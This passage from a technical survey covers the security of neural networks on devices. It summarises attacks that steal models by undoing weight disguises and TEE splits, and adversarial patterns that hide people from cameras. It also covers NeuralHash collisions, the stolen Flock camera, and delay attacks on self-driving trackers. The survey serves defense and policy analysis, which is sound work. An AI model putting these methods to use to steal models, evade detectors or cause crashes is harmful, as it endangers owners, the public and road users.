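Zhang and colleagues tested this on five kinds of split, including DarkneTZ and ShadowNet. The attacker combined the exposed weights with a public model and trained the combined model on the protected model's answers. The number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the original training data. The stolen models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those stolen from a model entirely inside a TEE. Models stolen without any protection in place were 4.24 times as accurate as that same baseline, so the splits provided very little protection.

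Membership inference also remained 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as it was against a fully protected model, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected one.

Putting more layers in the trusted execution environment (TEE) would help, but the number needed varied so much between models and datasets that developers would have to test every case. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting the model after training. Ordinary training spreads what the model learns from private data across all the layers, so a later split cannot cleanly isolate it.

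Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data. The slices run in the TEE, while the accelerator handles the public part, which anyone could download anyway. In their tests, this was as secure as putting the whole model in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits and no loss of accuracy. But a developer who already has a trained model would have to retrain it in this form. The researchers also assumed that the app reveals only a label, without confidence scores, and they did not consider side channels.

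#### Matching directions

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, showed how to undo the disguise in the example above. Each column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction, and shuffling the order of the columns changes neither. Further training usually turns the arrows only slightly, so a disguised column still points almost the same way as the public column it came from.

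Suppose the three columns of the public model are (2.9, 4.1), (5.1, −2.1) and (−1.1, 5.9). The attacker sees the disguised column (6, 8) and calculates the cosine of the angle between it and each public column. A cosine of 1 means that two columns point in the same direction. The cosines are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.68, so (6, 8) must be column 1. It is about twice as long as the public column, which also reveals the secret number. In a real layer with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated columns are nearly perpendicular, so the correct match stands out even more.

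The attack, ArrowMatch, repeats this for every column and then corrects the lengths with a little training. It was tested against five published disguises, and the stolen models performed 1.67 times as well as models stolen through queries alone, almost the same as the 1.70 times measured with no protection. The attack needs a public pre-trained model to start from, so a developer who trained a model from scratch would not be exposed to it in this form.

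#### ArrowCloak and how it failed

Wang and colleagues proposed a defense called ArrowCloak, which also turns the arrows. The TEE adds a different multiple of one secret arrow v to each column:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is the private column, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. Suppose v is (4, −3) and both secret numbers for column 1 are 2. The disguised column is then (14, 2). Its cosine is now 0.69 with the correct public column and 0.86 with column 2, so ArrowMatch wrongly picks column 2.

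The TEE can still correct the result with little computation. For the inputs 2 and 1, the accelerator returns 30. The TEE calculates the effect of v once (2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5), then subtracts 2 × 5 to get 20 and divides by 2 to get the correct answer, 10.

Under the ArrowMatch attack, the defense leaked only about 10% more than a model kept entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an Intel processor, it was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE, but took about 46% longer than splitting the model without disguising its weights.

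But every disguised column contains some of the same secret arrow v, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break the disguise. The attack finds the direction in which the disguised columns vary most, which is usually close to v. It then removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns and compares what remains. Hardly anything would remain in the two-dimensional example, but a real column with 768 dimensions keeps 767 of them.

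The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns in six tests. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. The attacker needed only the public model and the disguised weights, with no queries or training data.

Wang and colleagues argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as *learning with errors*, a problem that underlies some modern encryption. They rewrote their formula to look like that problem. A security proof must work in the opposite direction, showing that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem. Liu and colleagues point out that this step is missing and that the arithmetic contains errors.

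Using more secret arrows weakens the attack but requires more computation in the TEE. With 512 arrows, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48.05% of inputs in a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, so a thief with some labeled data might be able to repair the model. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, correcting for 512 arrows would take 786,432 multiplications, more than the layer itself requires.

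Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 with a different attack, Collapse. They showed that the disguises in seven published defenses, including ArrowCloak, are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few individual weights, and L adds multiples of a few secret vectors. In some of these defenses, the TEE regularly changes its secrets so that an attacker can't gather many results under the same ones. Collapse exploits these changes, which give the attacker several disguised versions of the same weights. With four versions, she can separate L from the rest. She then compares the columns with the public model and trains the copy on a small amount of data.

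Zhou and colleagues also propose a new disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced stolen models to the black-box level on average, but they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form and don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had looked just as good against ArrowMatch. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also describes disguises with security guarantees as slow and fast ones as insecure, and offers another design meant to avoid this tradeoff.

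For now, developers have better reason to trust designs that keep all the private weights inside the TEE, such as TZ-LLM or TEESlice, than designs that disguise them.

### Checking the device before sending the key

A TEE protects a model only if the device really has one and it runs the right software. Suppose a company supplies an inspection model to a factory that owns and maintains the computers. The company can't visit every machine, and the factory's staff could replace any software on them. In *remote attestation*, a device proves what software it is running before it receives the key to the model:

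1. The company sends the device a random number.
2. The TEE calculates a hash of the software loaded in it. It signs the hash and the random number with a key built into the chip.
3. The company verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number shows that the reply isn't a recording of an earlier one.
4. If everything matches, the company sends the key to the encrypted model in a form that only this TEE can open.

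In outline, Offline Model Guard, an early design for phones, checks the protected software before delivering the encrypted model, then decrypts the model only inside the protected area. The model can then run without a connection.

Attestation can also cover the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a system for microcontrollers that issues two signed statements, one about the device and one about its model. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes a method that embeds a hidden signature in a language model's activations. The TEE checks for this signature to detect a replaced or forged model.

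A successful check shows that the approved software is present, but not that it is free of flaws. If that software sends poorly disguised weights to an accelerator, the factory can steal them and still pass every check. The company also has to trust the chip's maker, because the checks rely on the maker's key. Once a device has the model's decryption key and works offline, the company can't easily take that key back.

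### Proving that a copy is stolen

A *watermark* can help an owner show that a suspicious model is a copy, though it doesn't prevent theft. *THEMIS*, by Huang and colleagues, adds watermarks to models in finished apps. The watermark is a response planted in the model and triggered by a secret pattern. For instance, a traffic-sign model might label a stop sign "keep left" whenever a certain small pattern appears in the picture. The owner can test a competitor's app by showing it such pictures, without access to the weights.

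THEMIS watermarks a model without ordinary training. It runs marked pictures through the network and records the inputs and scores of the last layer. It then swaps the score of the correct label with that of the planted one and calculates the weights that would produce the swapped scores. A model counts as a copy if it gives the planted answer to more than 40% of the marked pictures. Models watermarked with the team's own method gave that answer more than 80% of the time, while models without the watermark stayed well below 40%.

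The tool worked on 327 of 403 Android apps. The others either blocked repackaging or decrypted their models in ways the tool couldn't follow. It is meant for app stores, which could avoid the repackaging problem by getting the developer's permission.

An app store usually wouldn't have the developer's training data, though, and the watermark reduces accuracy more without it. In one test with no suitable data, a traffic-sign model's accuracy fell from 88.06% to 75.30%. With the full dataset, no model lost more than 0.87 points. Few developers would accept a loss of almost 13 points to make a theft easier to prove.

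The watermark is also a backdoor. In a demonstration on a skin cancer app, the mark changed the answer from melanoma to dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. Anyone who discovers the mark can cause the same mistake in every copy of the app, so the owner of a medical or driving model should choose carefully which answers the watermark swaps.

It is also unclear how well the watermark would survive a determined thief's attacks. It remained detectable after three attacks that train an imitation on the model's answers. The team didn't test further training or pruning, reasoning that models in apps are read-only. But THEMIS makes such models writable, and REOM restores their gradients, so a thief could train them further or prune them. Huang and colleagues add in their survey that a thief could convert the model to another format or alter its inputs and outputs inside the new app, either of which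 might disrupt the planted response.

### Which attacks the defenses address

Most of this research aims to protect the developer's property. The 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed seem to include ten earlier surveys, which leaves 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defenses. By their count, 27 of the 44 defense papers (61%) address model theft, although their abstract gives the share as half. Only four of the 17 attack papers are mainly about theft. Six are about adversarial attacks, which none of the defense papers explicitly addresses.

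The zero partly reflects how they searched. They looked for papers that mention on-device or edge inference, mobile AI or similar terms, which would miss much of the general work on adversarial training. The search also ended in December 2025, before VeilNN proposed giving each device a different variant of a model. And they themselves describe FakeNN, one of the 44 defenses, as meant to counter adversarial attacks as well as theft.

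Huang and colleagues' survey counts obfuscation as a defense against adversarial attacks, because an attacker who can't read the weights can't calculate gradients. Any defense that hides the weights has this benefit, but attackers can still use black-box methods, which often succeed too. A misleading sticker on a stop sign could still make the model give the wrong answer, even if a perfect TEE protected the computation from interference.

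The imbalance is therefore real, even if the zero exaggerates it. One likely reason is that developers lose money when a model is stolen, while attacks that make a model give wrong outputs mostly harm the people who depend on it.

| Defense | What it stops or hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator, DynaMO) | Automatic copying of model files and reading of weights | Monitoring the app while it runs; copying the scrambled model whole |
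| Binding to an app (MMGuard) | Using the model in another app; loading an altered model | Changing the app's own checks; using the original app as a service |
| Whole model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | Reading the weights from storage or memory, even with control of the operating system | Queries, misleading inputs and side channels; few apps can use it |
| Selected parts in a TEE (DarkneTZ, TensorShield) | Copying the complete model directly | Rebuilding the hidden parts from a public model, which Zhang and colleagues showed for DarkneTZ |
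| Public model with private slices in a TEE (TEESlice) | Reading any privately trained weights | Queries, misleading inputs and side channels; finished models need retraining |
| Disguised weights on an accelerator (ShadowNet, ArrowCloak) | Direct use of the exposed weights | ArrowMatch against ShadowNet's kind of disguise; the attacks by Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues against ArrowCloak |
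| Remote attestation | Sending the key to a device with the wrong software | Flaws in the approved software; weights that leave the TEE |
| Watermarking (THEMIS) | Denying that a copied model is stolen | The theft itself; removal of the watermark; misuse of the secret mark |

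## Cameras and phones used for surveillance

A street camera records far more video than anyone can watch, and sending all of it over a mobile network would be expensive. Manufacturers therefore put neural networks in the camera to pick out the useful moments. This leaves the models and some of the footage in a device on a pole, where strangers can reach them.

### What runs in the camera

A *detector* is a network that draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives the box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. To check a license plate, a system detects the vehicle, finds the plate, reads its characters and compares them with a watch list, such as a list of stolen cars. To recognize a face, a system uses a network to turn the face into a list of numbers, and reports a match if that list is similar enough to the list for a stored face.

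Each step can run in the camera or on a server. Wyze, which makes cheap home cameras, does the detection in the camera. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, examines Wyze's software and describes a model that detects people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces. The owner gets an alert about a person only if the model's confidence is above 0.5.

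Flock Safety, the largest supplier of plate readers to US police, splits the processing between its cameras and its servers. The cameras detect vehicles, then choose, crop and upload the best pictures. The servers appear to read the plates, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). They also keep a searchable record of when and where each vehicle passed. *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 agencies could search the records of one Georgia city, Alpharetta.

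### The stolen Flock camera

In September 2026, 404 Media and WIRED published a joint analysis of a Flock camera that hackers had taken down from above a road. The hackers, who call themselves stegan0gram, copied nearly all of the camera's storage and found an encryption key there that unlocked recorded footage. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The camera had been in use, so the copy shows how such a device behaves in service.

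The readable footage included 27,321 silent video clips, each one or two seconds long. The logs covered about 21 days, spread over several periods, in which the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and produced 1.6 million images. TechSpot reports that the camera typically took 28 images per vehicle, and more than 100 of some. It photographed about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on the busiest, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). The average over the 21 days is about 2,400, perhaps because some of the logs cover only part of a day.

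The detection software detects people and bicycles as well as vehicles and license plates. When it detects a person, it records the person's position in the picture and its confidence in the detection. Tests on the recovered clips found people in only 11 of them, all on motorcycles, so this camera wasn't recording many pedestrians. The software sometimes mistook bumper stickers for plates, and once an American flag patch on a saddlebag. The journalists found no evidence of active face recognition on the camera, but a server could still analyze faces in the pictures it receives.

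In *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, Lee (2026) found that the camera ran Android 8.1, a version from 2017, with a security patch level of June 2018, although Flock had built this copy of the software in June 2025. Lee listed publicly known flaws that the camera probably had but didn't test for them. The patch level doesn't show whether those flaws remain, because a company can fix individual flaws without changing it. Flock says it does this. In *Flock Security Testing 2026*, Castaldo (2026), the company's security chief, writes that its engineers make their own patches for Android 8.1 and that first-generation cameras don't need new hardware.

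The camera was also unreliable. Its logs contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. A camera that fails this often can miss a car police are looking for, even if nobody attacks it.

Flock responded that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the flaws through its official process, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Flock had acknowledged similar findings by the researcher Jon Gaines in 2025, but said then that the flaws required physical access and that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. The flaws do require physical access, but that requirement offers little protection when a camera hangs beside a public road. The recovered clips are hard to reconcile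 with the claim that images stay on the camera only briefly.

Castaldo reports that Flock has since added Secure Boot to older cameras. With Secure Boot, each piece of software checks the digital signature of the next before starting it, so an altered system won't run and a stolen camera is harder to take over. Secure Boot doesn't encrypt the footage, so the protection of stored images still depends on where the camera keeps its encryption key.

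### Was the cloud network compromised?

A former Secret Service cybercrime expert said the theft did not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network, according to *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The published evidence fits this view, since the hackers got footage from one camera and nobody has reported that they used the camera to enter Flock's servers.

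But Flock Safety had gone further, telling a city that it was impossible to access its cloud through a camera. Lee found credentials for Flock's servers in the camera's software. He did not try them because using them without permission would be illegal, so it is unclear whether they still worked or how much access they would have given. The lack of a known intrusion is weaker evidence than a test would be.

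Flock paid the security firm Bishop Fox to test its cameras, apps, source code and cloud between January and March 2026. The firm found 36 issues. Flock says it fixed all nine rated critical or high and that none had led to outside access. The public summary is difficult to check because its figures are inconsistent and only customers can get the full report. The summary counts 24 issues as fixed, but its breakdown by severity lists only 28 issues and 25 fixes.

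In September 2026, Flock also told customers about a separate incident. In late 2025, someone had used an exposed key to take the names, types and locations of customers' devices from an outside map service. Flock said in the notice that no plate images or video were exposed, as quoted in a critical account, *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026). A statement that the stolen camera didn't compromise the cloud can therefore be true even if customer data was lost by another route.

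The copied software may be more useful to an attacker than the clips. Anyone who can read the detector in it could use their own computer to work out patterns that mislead it, as researchers have done with models from phone apps, and then try those patterns on other cameras that run the same version. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on Flock's detector.

### The cameras anyone could watch

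Flock's Condor cameras can turn and zoom, and are meant to record people. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of them were open to the internet without a password. Anyone who found one could watch live, download 30 days of video, read its logs and change its settings.

The technologist Benn Jordan discovered the exposure and shared it with Gaines. A reporter then stood in front of a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Other cameras showed children on a playground. One zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia, and another filmed him farther along. Jordan said he could identify people in the footage with publicly available tools.

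The neural network made this exposure worse. A fixed camera with a wide view might have shown the rollerblader as a few dozen pixels, but the Condor followed him closely enough for viewers to see what was on his phone. The camera's settings were also exposed, so a stranger might have been able to change them.

### Hiding from a detector

Researchers have tried to hide people from detectors with printed patterns. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé computed a colorful square that could hide a person from YOLOv2, a popular detector, when the person held it in front of their body. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt and accounted for the way cloth wrinkles. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames in physical tests, compared with 74% when they added the pattern digitally.

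Both teams had white-box access to an old detector. Tracey and colleagues tried something simpler on the model in a Wyze camera. They pasted pictures of other objects over people to see which lowered the confidence most, then printed the best ones and held them up:

| What the person held | Confidence in a person | Confidence in the other object | Alert about a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a car | Not detected | 0.87 (vehicle) | No |
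| Same photograph, car masked out | 0.82 | None reported | Yes |
| Picture of a dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | No |
| Same photograph, dog masked out | 0.81 | None reported | Yes |

The masked versions show that the printed picture caused the failure, not the person's pose or the lighting. But small changes in distance and angle made the effect appear or disappear, and the team judged the pictures too unreliable for a real attack.

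Geometry explains much of this. The Wyze model shrinks each frame to 448 by 256 pixels. Suppose the lens takes in 90 degrees, so that at a distance of 3 meters the frame covers a strip 6 meters wide. A pattern 40 centimeters wide then fills 448 × 0.4 / 6, or about 30 pixels. Turning it away from the camera by 60 degrees halves its apparent width:

| Distance | Width when facing the camera | Width when turned 60 degrees |
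|---|---|---|
| 3 meters | 30 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 5 meters | 18 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 10 meters | 9 pixels | 4 pixels |

At 10 meters, the camera no longer captures the fine detail of a calculated pattern, but a person 1.7 meters tall still covers about 38 pixels from head to foot. The person can therefore remain recognizable after the pattern has stopped working. Someone walking past a camera also appears in many frames, and the pattern has to work in nearly all of them. If it hid its wearer in 57% of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of staying hidden for five frames in a row would be 0.57⁵, or 6%. Neighboring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is probably higher, but the per-frame success rate still overstates how useful such clothing is.

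*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating pattern that covers a whole garment, so that a part able to fool the detector faces the camera from any side. The pattern can't restore detail that the camera loses at a distance.

Some attacks alter only the face. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. The rest of the body stays visible, so a person with a disguised face would probably still trigger a person alert on the Wyze camera. A face alone did not trigger one, which suggests that the camera's model relies on other parts of the body.

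An attacker who controls the camera doesn't need a pattern to fool it. Tracey and colleagues changed two settings files on a camera they had taken over, which let them suppress detections or label a person as a package. For a burglar, a mask and a hood are still cheaper than any of these methods, and they also hide the burglar's face from anyone who later watches the video.

### Wrong plates and wrong faces

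Ordinary errors have caused more documented harm than printed patterns meant to fool cameras. Even an accurate license plate reader can produce mostly false alerts, because very few passing cars are on a watch list.

Suppose a system reads 50,000 plates, about as many as the vehicles that the stolen Flock camera photographed in its 21 days of logs. Five of the cars really are on the list, and the system catches all five. It also misreads 0.1% of plates as a number on the list, which makes 50 false alerts. The share of alerts that are correct is

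5 / (5 + 50) = 9%

The system was right about 99.9% of the plates, but ten of every eleven alerts concerned an innocent driver. Half of the alerts would be correct if the error rate fell to 0.01%, or if an officer compared the photograph with each alert and caught 90% of the mistakes.

The assumed rate of 0.1% is probably high, because most misread plates match nothing on the list. If the system misreads 1% of plates and one misreading in 1,000 matches the list, 50,000 plates produce an average of only 0.5 false alerts. Misreadings match a longer list more often, so the police influence the rate of false alerts when they decide whom to include.

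In 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread a 3 on Denise Green's license plate as a 7, and the resulting number matched a stolen vehicle's plate. According to the federal appeals court's 2014 opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, the camera's photograph was too blurry to read, and officers stopped her at gunpoint without checking the plate on her car. Looking at the plate would have revealed the camera's error.

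Police can also make a wrongful stop when the plate is read correctly. Hinds's *The Unblinking Network* lists outdated watch lists, data-entry mistakes and misread plates among the reasons police have held innocent people at gunpoint. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four children out of their car because its plate number matched a stolen Montana motorcycle's. A model that read characters more accurately would have helped only if it also read the state.

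*Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail in Florida because of wrong information from a Flock system. She had the same model of car as people whom police suspected of a crime a few miles away. Thousands of cars can share a model, so a matching model justifies only further investigation.

Large face searches are risky for the same reason. If photos of two different people falsely match once in a million comparisons, a search of a million stored faces will produce one false match on average, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. The false match is also likely to resemble the suspect, so a human check is less reliable than it is for a license plate.

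Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition search matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his old driver's license photo. They held him for about 30 hours for a theft he hadn't committed. In 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. Both searches ran on police computers rather than on the cameras. Matching on the camera would have the same problem with less computing power, and compressing the model can make errors more common for underrepresented groups. An officer might also have less time to question an alert that arrives while the person is still in view.

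### Does processing on the device protect privacy?

The case for running a model on the device is strongest when its output also stays there. A home camera can detect a person without sending hours of living-room video to someone else's servers, and a phone can recognize its owner's face without uploading a picture of it.

Processing video on the camera protects privacy less when the camera sends its results elsewhere. A plate number with a time and place may take up only 100 bytes, but it can reveal more about a person than an hour of unwatched video. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a man in Norfolk, Virginia, whose car appeared in Flock's records 526 times in four months, about four times a day. Those records could show where he works and when he goes home.

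Small records also make mass surveillance cheap. Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) gives Flock's own count of its cameras as more than 120,000. If each recorded 3,300 vehicles a day, which is surely too many for most of them, the daily total at 100 bytes per vehicle would be

120,000 × 3,300 × 100 bytes ≈ 40 GB

This would fit on an ordinary phone. Sending and storing continuous video from the same cameras would cost far more, and a person or program would still have to search it. Processing the video in the camera removes an expense that used to protect people of no particular interest from surveillance.

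Flock also uploads pictures, which allow other searches. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes a 2024 company presentation about finding cars by their bumper stickers and roof racks. According to data that 404 Media reviewed, police have also searched for people by description, such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", sometimes across hundreds of cameras at once. Some searches included race or signs of political affiliation.

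The camera's owner or maker can also change what it does after people have agreed to it. Wyze cameras download their detection software from the company. Tracey and colleagues found additional models on one camera, whose file names suggest face capture and plate detection. The camera wasn't using these models and worked normally without them, so they aren't evidence of secret face recognition, but they do show that adding it might take only a small change. People in front of a camera can't tell when an update adds face recognition.

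Storing footage on the camera brings back some of the risk that processing it there removes. A thief who takes one camera gets footage from only one place, but a break-in at a central database could expose millions of people. For this reason EFF, a digital rights group, calls Flock a single point of failure. A system that stores pictures at the camera and records on a server has both weaknesses. To judge a privacy claim, a city therefore needs to know what data leaves the camera, who can search it and how long it is kept, all of which matter much more than where the neural network runs.

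### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a 96-bit perceptual hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The phone would compare this hash with an encrypted list of hashes of the known images, and Apple could examine the matching pictures only after about 30 matches.

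This threshold gave good protection against accidents. In its published security review, Apple assumed that at most one photograph in a million would match by mistake. A library of 100,000 photographs would then have 0.1 false matches on average. If these occur independently, the chance of 30 is about

0.1³⁰ / (30 × 29 × … × 1) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶³

The calculation doesn't apply to someone who makes false matches on purpose. NeuralHash was already in Apple's operating systems, and within two weeks of the announcement a developer had extracted it and converted it to a standard format. Others soon published pairs of different images with the same hash. They used the method behind adversarial examples, changing an image's pixels step by step until it had the hash they wanted. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) also showed that small edits could change a picture's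 hash enough for it to escape detection.

An attacker could in theory have sent someone 30 innocent-looking pictures that matched Apple's list, to get that person reported. The attacker would have needed to know hashes on the list, which Apple concealed, and the victim would have had to save the pictures to iCloud. Apple also planned to check matches with a second, secret hash on its servers and a human review, and said the extracted version of the hash function wasn't the final one. These were serious obstacles to framing someone, but they did not stop offenders from altering pictures to avoid a match.

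Critics also objected that a government could have pressed Apple to add political images to the list, and phones would then have searched for them. Better hashing couldn't have prevented this. Apple promised to refuse such demands, and argued that outsiders could inspect software on a phone more easily than software on a server. The extraction of the model supports part of that argument, because it let outsiders find weaknesses before the system went into use. But they couldn't inspect the list, which was encrypted. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

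Like NeuralHash, Google's SafetyCore runs on the phone. It classifies pictures and blurs them for the recipient, whereas NeuralHash would have helped to report the phone's owner to a company and possibly to the police.

### Audits and limits proposed for cameras

By November 2026, at least nine proposals to limit plate readers were pending or expected in the US Congress, according to Focal News. The terms below come from that article and from Constantin, Smalley and Cox (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*:

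| Proposal in 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (July) | No federal purchase or use of automated surveillance systems; no federal money for state or local ones |
| Flock-Off Act (September) | No federal money for plate readers or biometric cameras, with some exceptions |
| No FLOCK Act (September) | Ties highway funding to limits on plate readers in the states |
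| FLAFO Act (September) | Federal agencies need a warrant to use networked plate readers, with exceptions such as emergencies |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (September) | Written approval for each search, supervisor audits, encryption, deletion after ten days except in active investigations, no face recognition |
| Ban Flock Act (October) | No federal use; no federal money for state or local governments that use the cameras; a right to sue the federal government |

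Most of these proposals rely on federal money because local governments buy the cameras. A similar amendment, proposed by two representatives in May, would have let recipients of highway funds use plate readers only for tolling, but it failed. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and more than 40 others supported the amendment, but the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both voted against it, according to *Legislation Killed Would Have Effectively Blocked Police LPR, Including Flock*.

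At 3,300 vehicles a day, cutting the storage period from 30 days to ten would reduce one camera's records from 99,000 sightings to 33,000. Flock announced in August that it would cut its standard period from a month to a week, though data from a search tied to a case number can be kept longer. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that much depends on the details. Even one week of records would include about 30 sightings of the man in Norfolk, enough to show most of his routine.

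Supervisor audits address a different abuse, officers looking up people they know. SlashGear describes a police chief in Kansas who searched for his former girlfriend's license plate 164 times in four months. A count of searches per plate would have revealed this quickly. Auditing the stated reasons for searches works less well if nobody rejects bad ones, and TechSpot reports that officers have entered nonsense as justification.

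The stolen Flock camera encrypted its footage but kept a usable key in the same storage, so a requirement to encrypt data is not enough on its own. It should also specify where the key must be kept, for example in protected hardware that won't release it to altered software. A ban on face recognition would likewise have to cover the servers, since inspecting the camera can't reveal what happens to a picture after upload. Neither measure would reduce misread plates. To address those errors, a city could require the supplier to publish how many alerts turn out to be wrong, and require officers to check the plate and the state before they stop anyone.

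Local governments have acted faster than Congress. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and moved to Axon, another supplier, with new rules on storing data and sharing them with federal authorities, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Smalley notes that, despite their names, the Stop Flock Abuse Act and the Ban Flock Act would apply to every maker of plate readers. This matters because a city that changes suppliers but not its rules may end up with much the same surveillance.

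## Cars, drones and robots that act on an on-board model

A self-driving car or a drone acts on its model's output within a fraction of a second, usually before anyone can check it, whereas a police officer can compare a license plate reader's alert with the car in front of her. Many mistakes by a self-driving car's model still do no harm, because other software processes the model's output before the car brakes.

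### From the camera to the brakes

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and traces how errors travel through a vehicle's software. In a typical self-driving car, detectors find objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combines the detections (*sensor fusion*), follows each object from frame to frame (*tracking*) and predicts where it will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes. Drones and ground robots usually use a simpler chain of steps, mainly to locate themselves and avoid nearby obstacles.

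Tracking compensates for brief detection errors. A tracker usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it, and adds a new object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row. Suppose a camera takes 20 frames per second and the tracker keeps a lost pedestrian for 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. If the detector misses her in a random 20% of frames, the chance of 30 misses in a row is 0.2³⁰, which is practically zero. But if a printed pattern hides her from the detector in every frame, the tracker will drop her after 1.5 seconds.

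Tracking can also prolong an error. If an attacker shifts an object's detected position for a few frames, the tracker may keep following the wrong path after the attack stops. Prediction can make a vehicle react to an error about a distant object. Faking a car less than 5 meters ahead of a modern lidar is difficult, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues. They consider it more feasible to fake a moving car farther away. The software predicts that this car will cut in, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision that can't happen.

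The planner ignores errors that don't affect its path, such as a phantom pedestrian standing well away from the road. Whether an attack causes harm therefore depends on the scene as well as the model. This analysis doesn't cover end-to-end systems, such as Tesla's current one, in which one large network turns camera images more or less directly into driving decisions. These systems have no separate tracker that engineers could test for error tolerance.

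### How much a delay matters

Although an additional 100 milliseconds of computing costs a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) only 3 meters, the effect on a collision can be large. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, needs 64 meters to stop from that speed. If it would have stopped just short of an obstacle, a delay of t seconds makes it hit the obstacle at

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t)

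where a is the braking rate and v the initial speed:

| Additional delay | Additional distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3 m | 23 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 52 km/h |
| 1.06 seconds | 32 m | 76 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | 75 m | 108 km/h, because the car hasn't started braking |

A car that keeps a generous distance can absorb a short delay, but not one of a second or more.

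*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) slows the tracker rather than the detection network, which is hard to slow because it does nearly the same calculations for every picture. Its altered pictures make the detector report phantom objects in one part of the image, then in another, so the tracker keeps adding new objects before it deletes the old ones. If the detector can report at most 100 objects per frame and the tracker keeps them for 30 frames, the tracker may have to compare 100 new detections with nearly 3,000 stored objects, which takes nearly 300,000 comparisons. With ten real objects and no phantoms, it would make only about 100.

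On a desktop graphics card, the attack raised the processing time of one common system from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds per frame. The team added such delays to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks and none without an attack. The simulated car never processed the altered pictures, and the attacker needed white-box access to the detector, so the crash rate shows how dangerous the delay would be but not how easily someone could cause it on a road.

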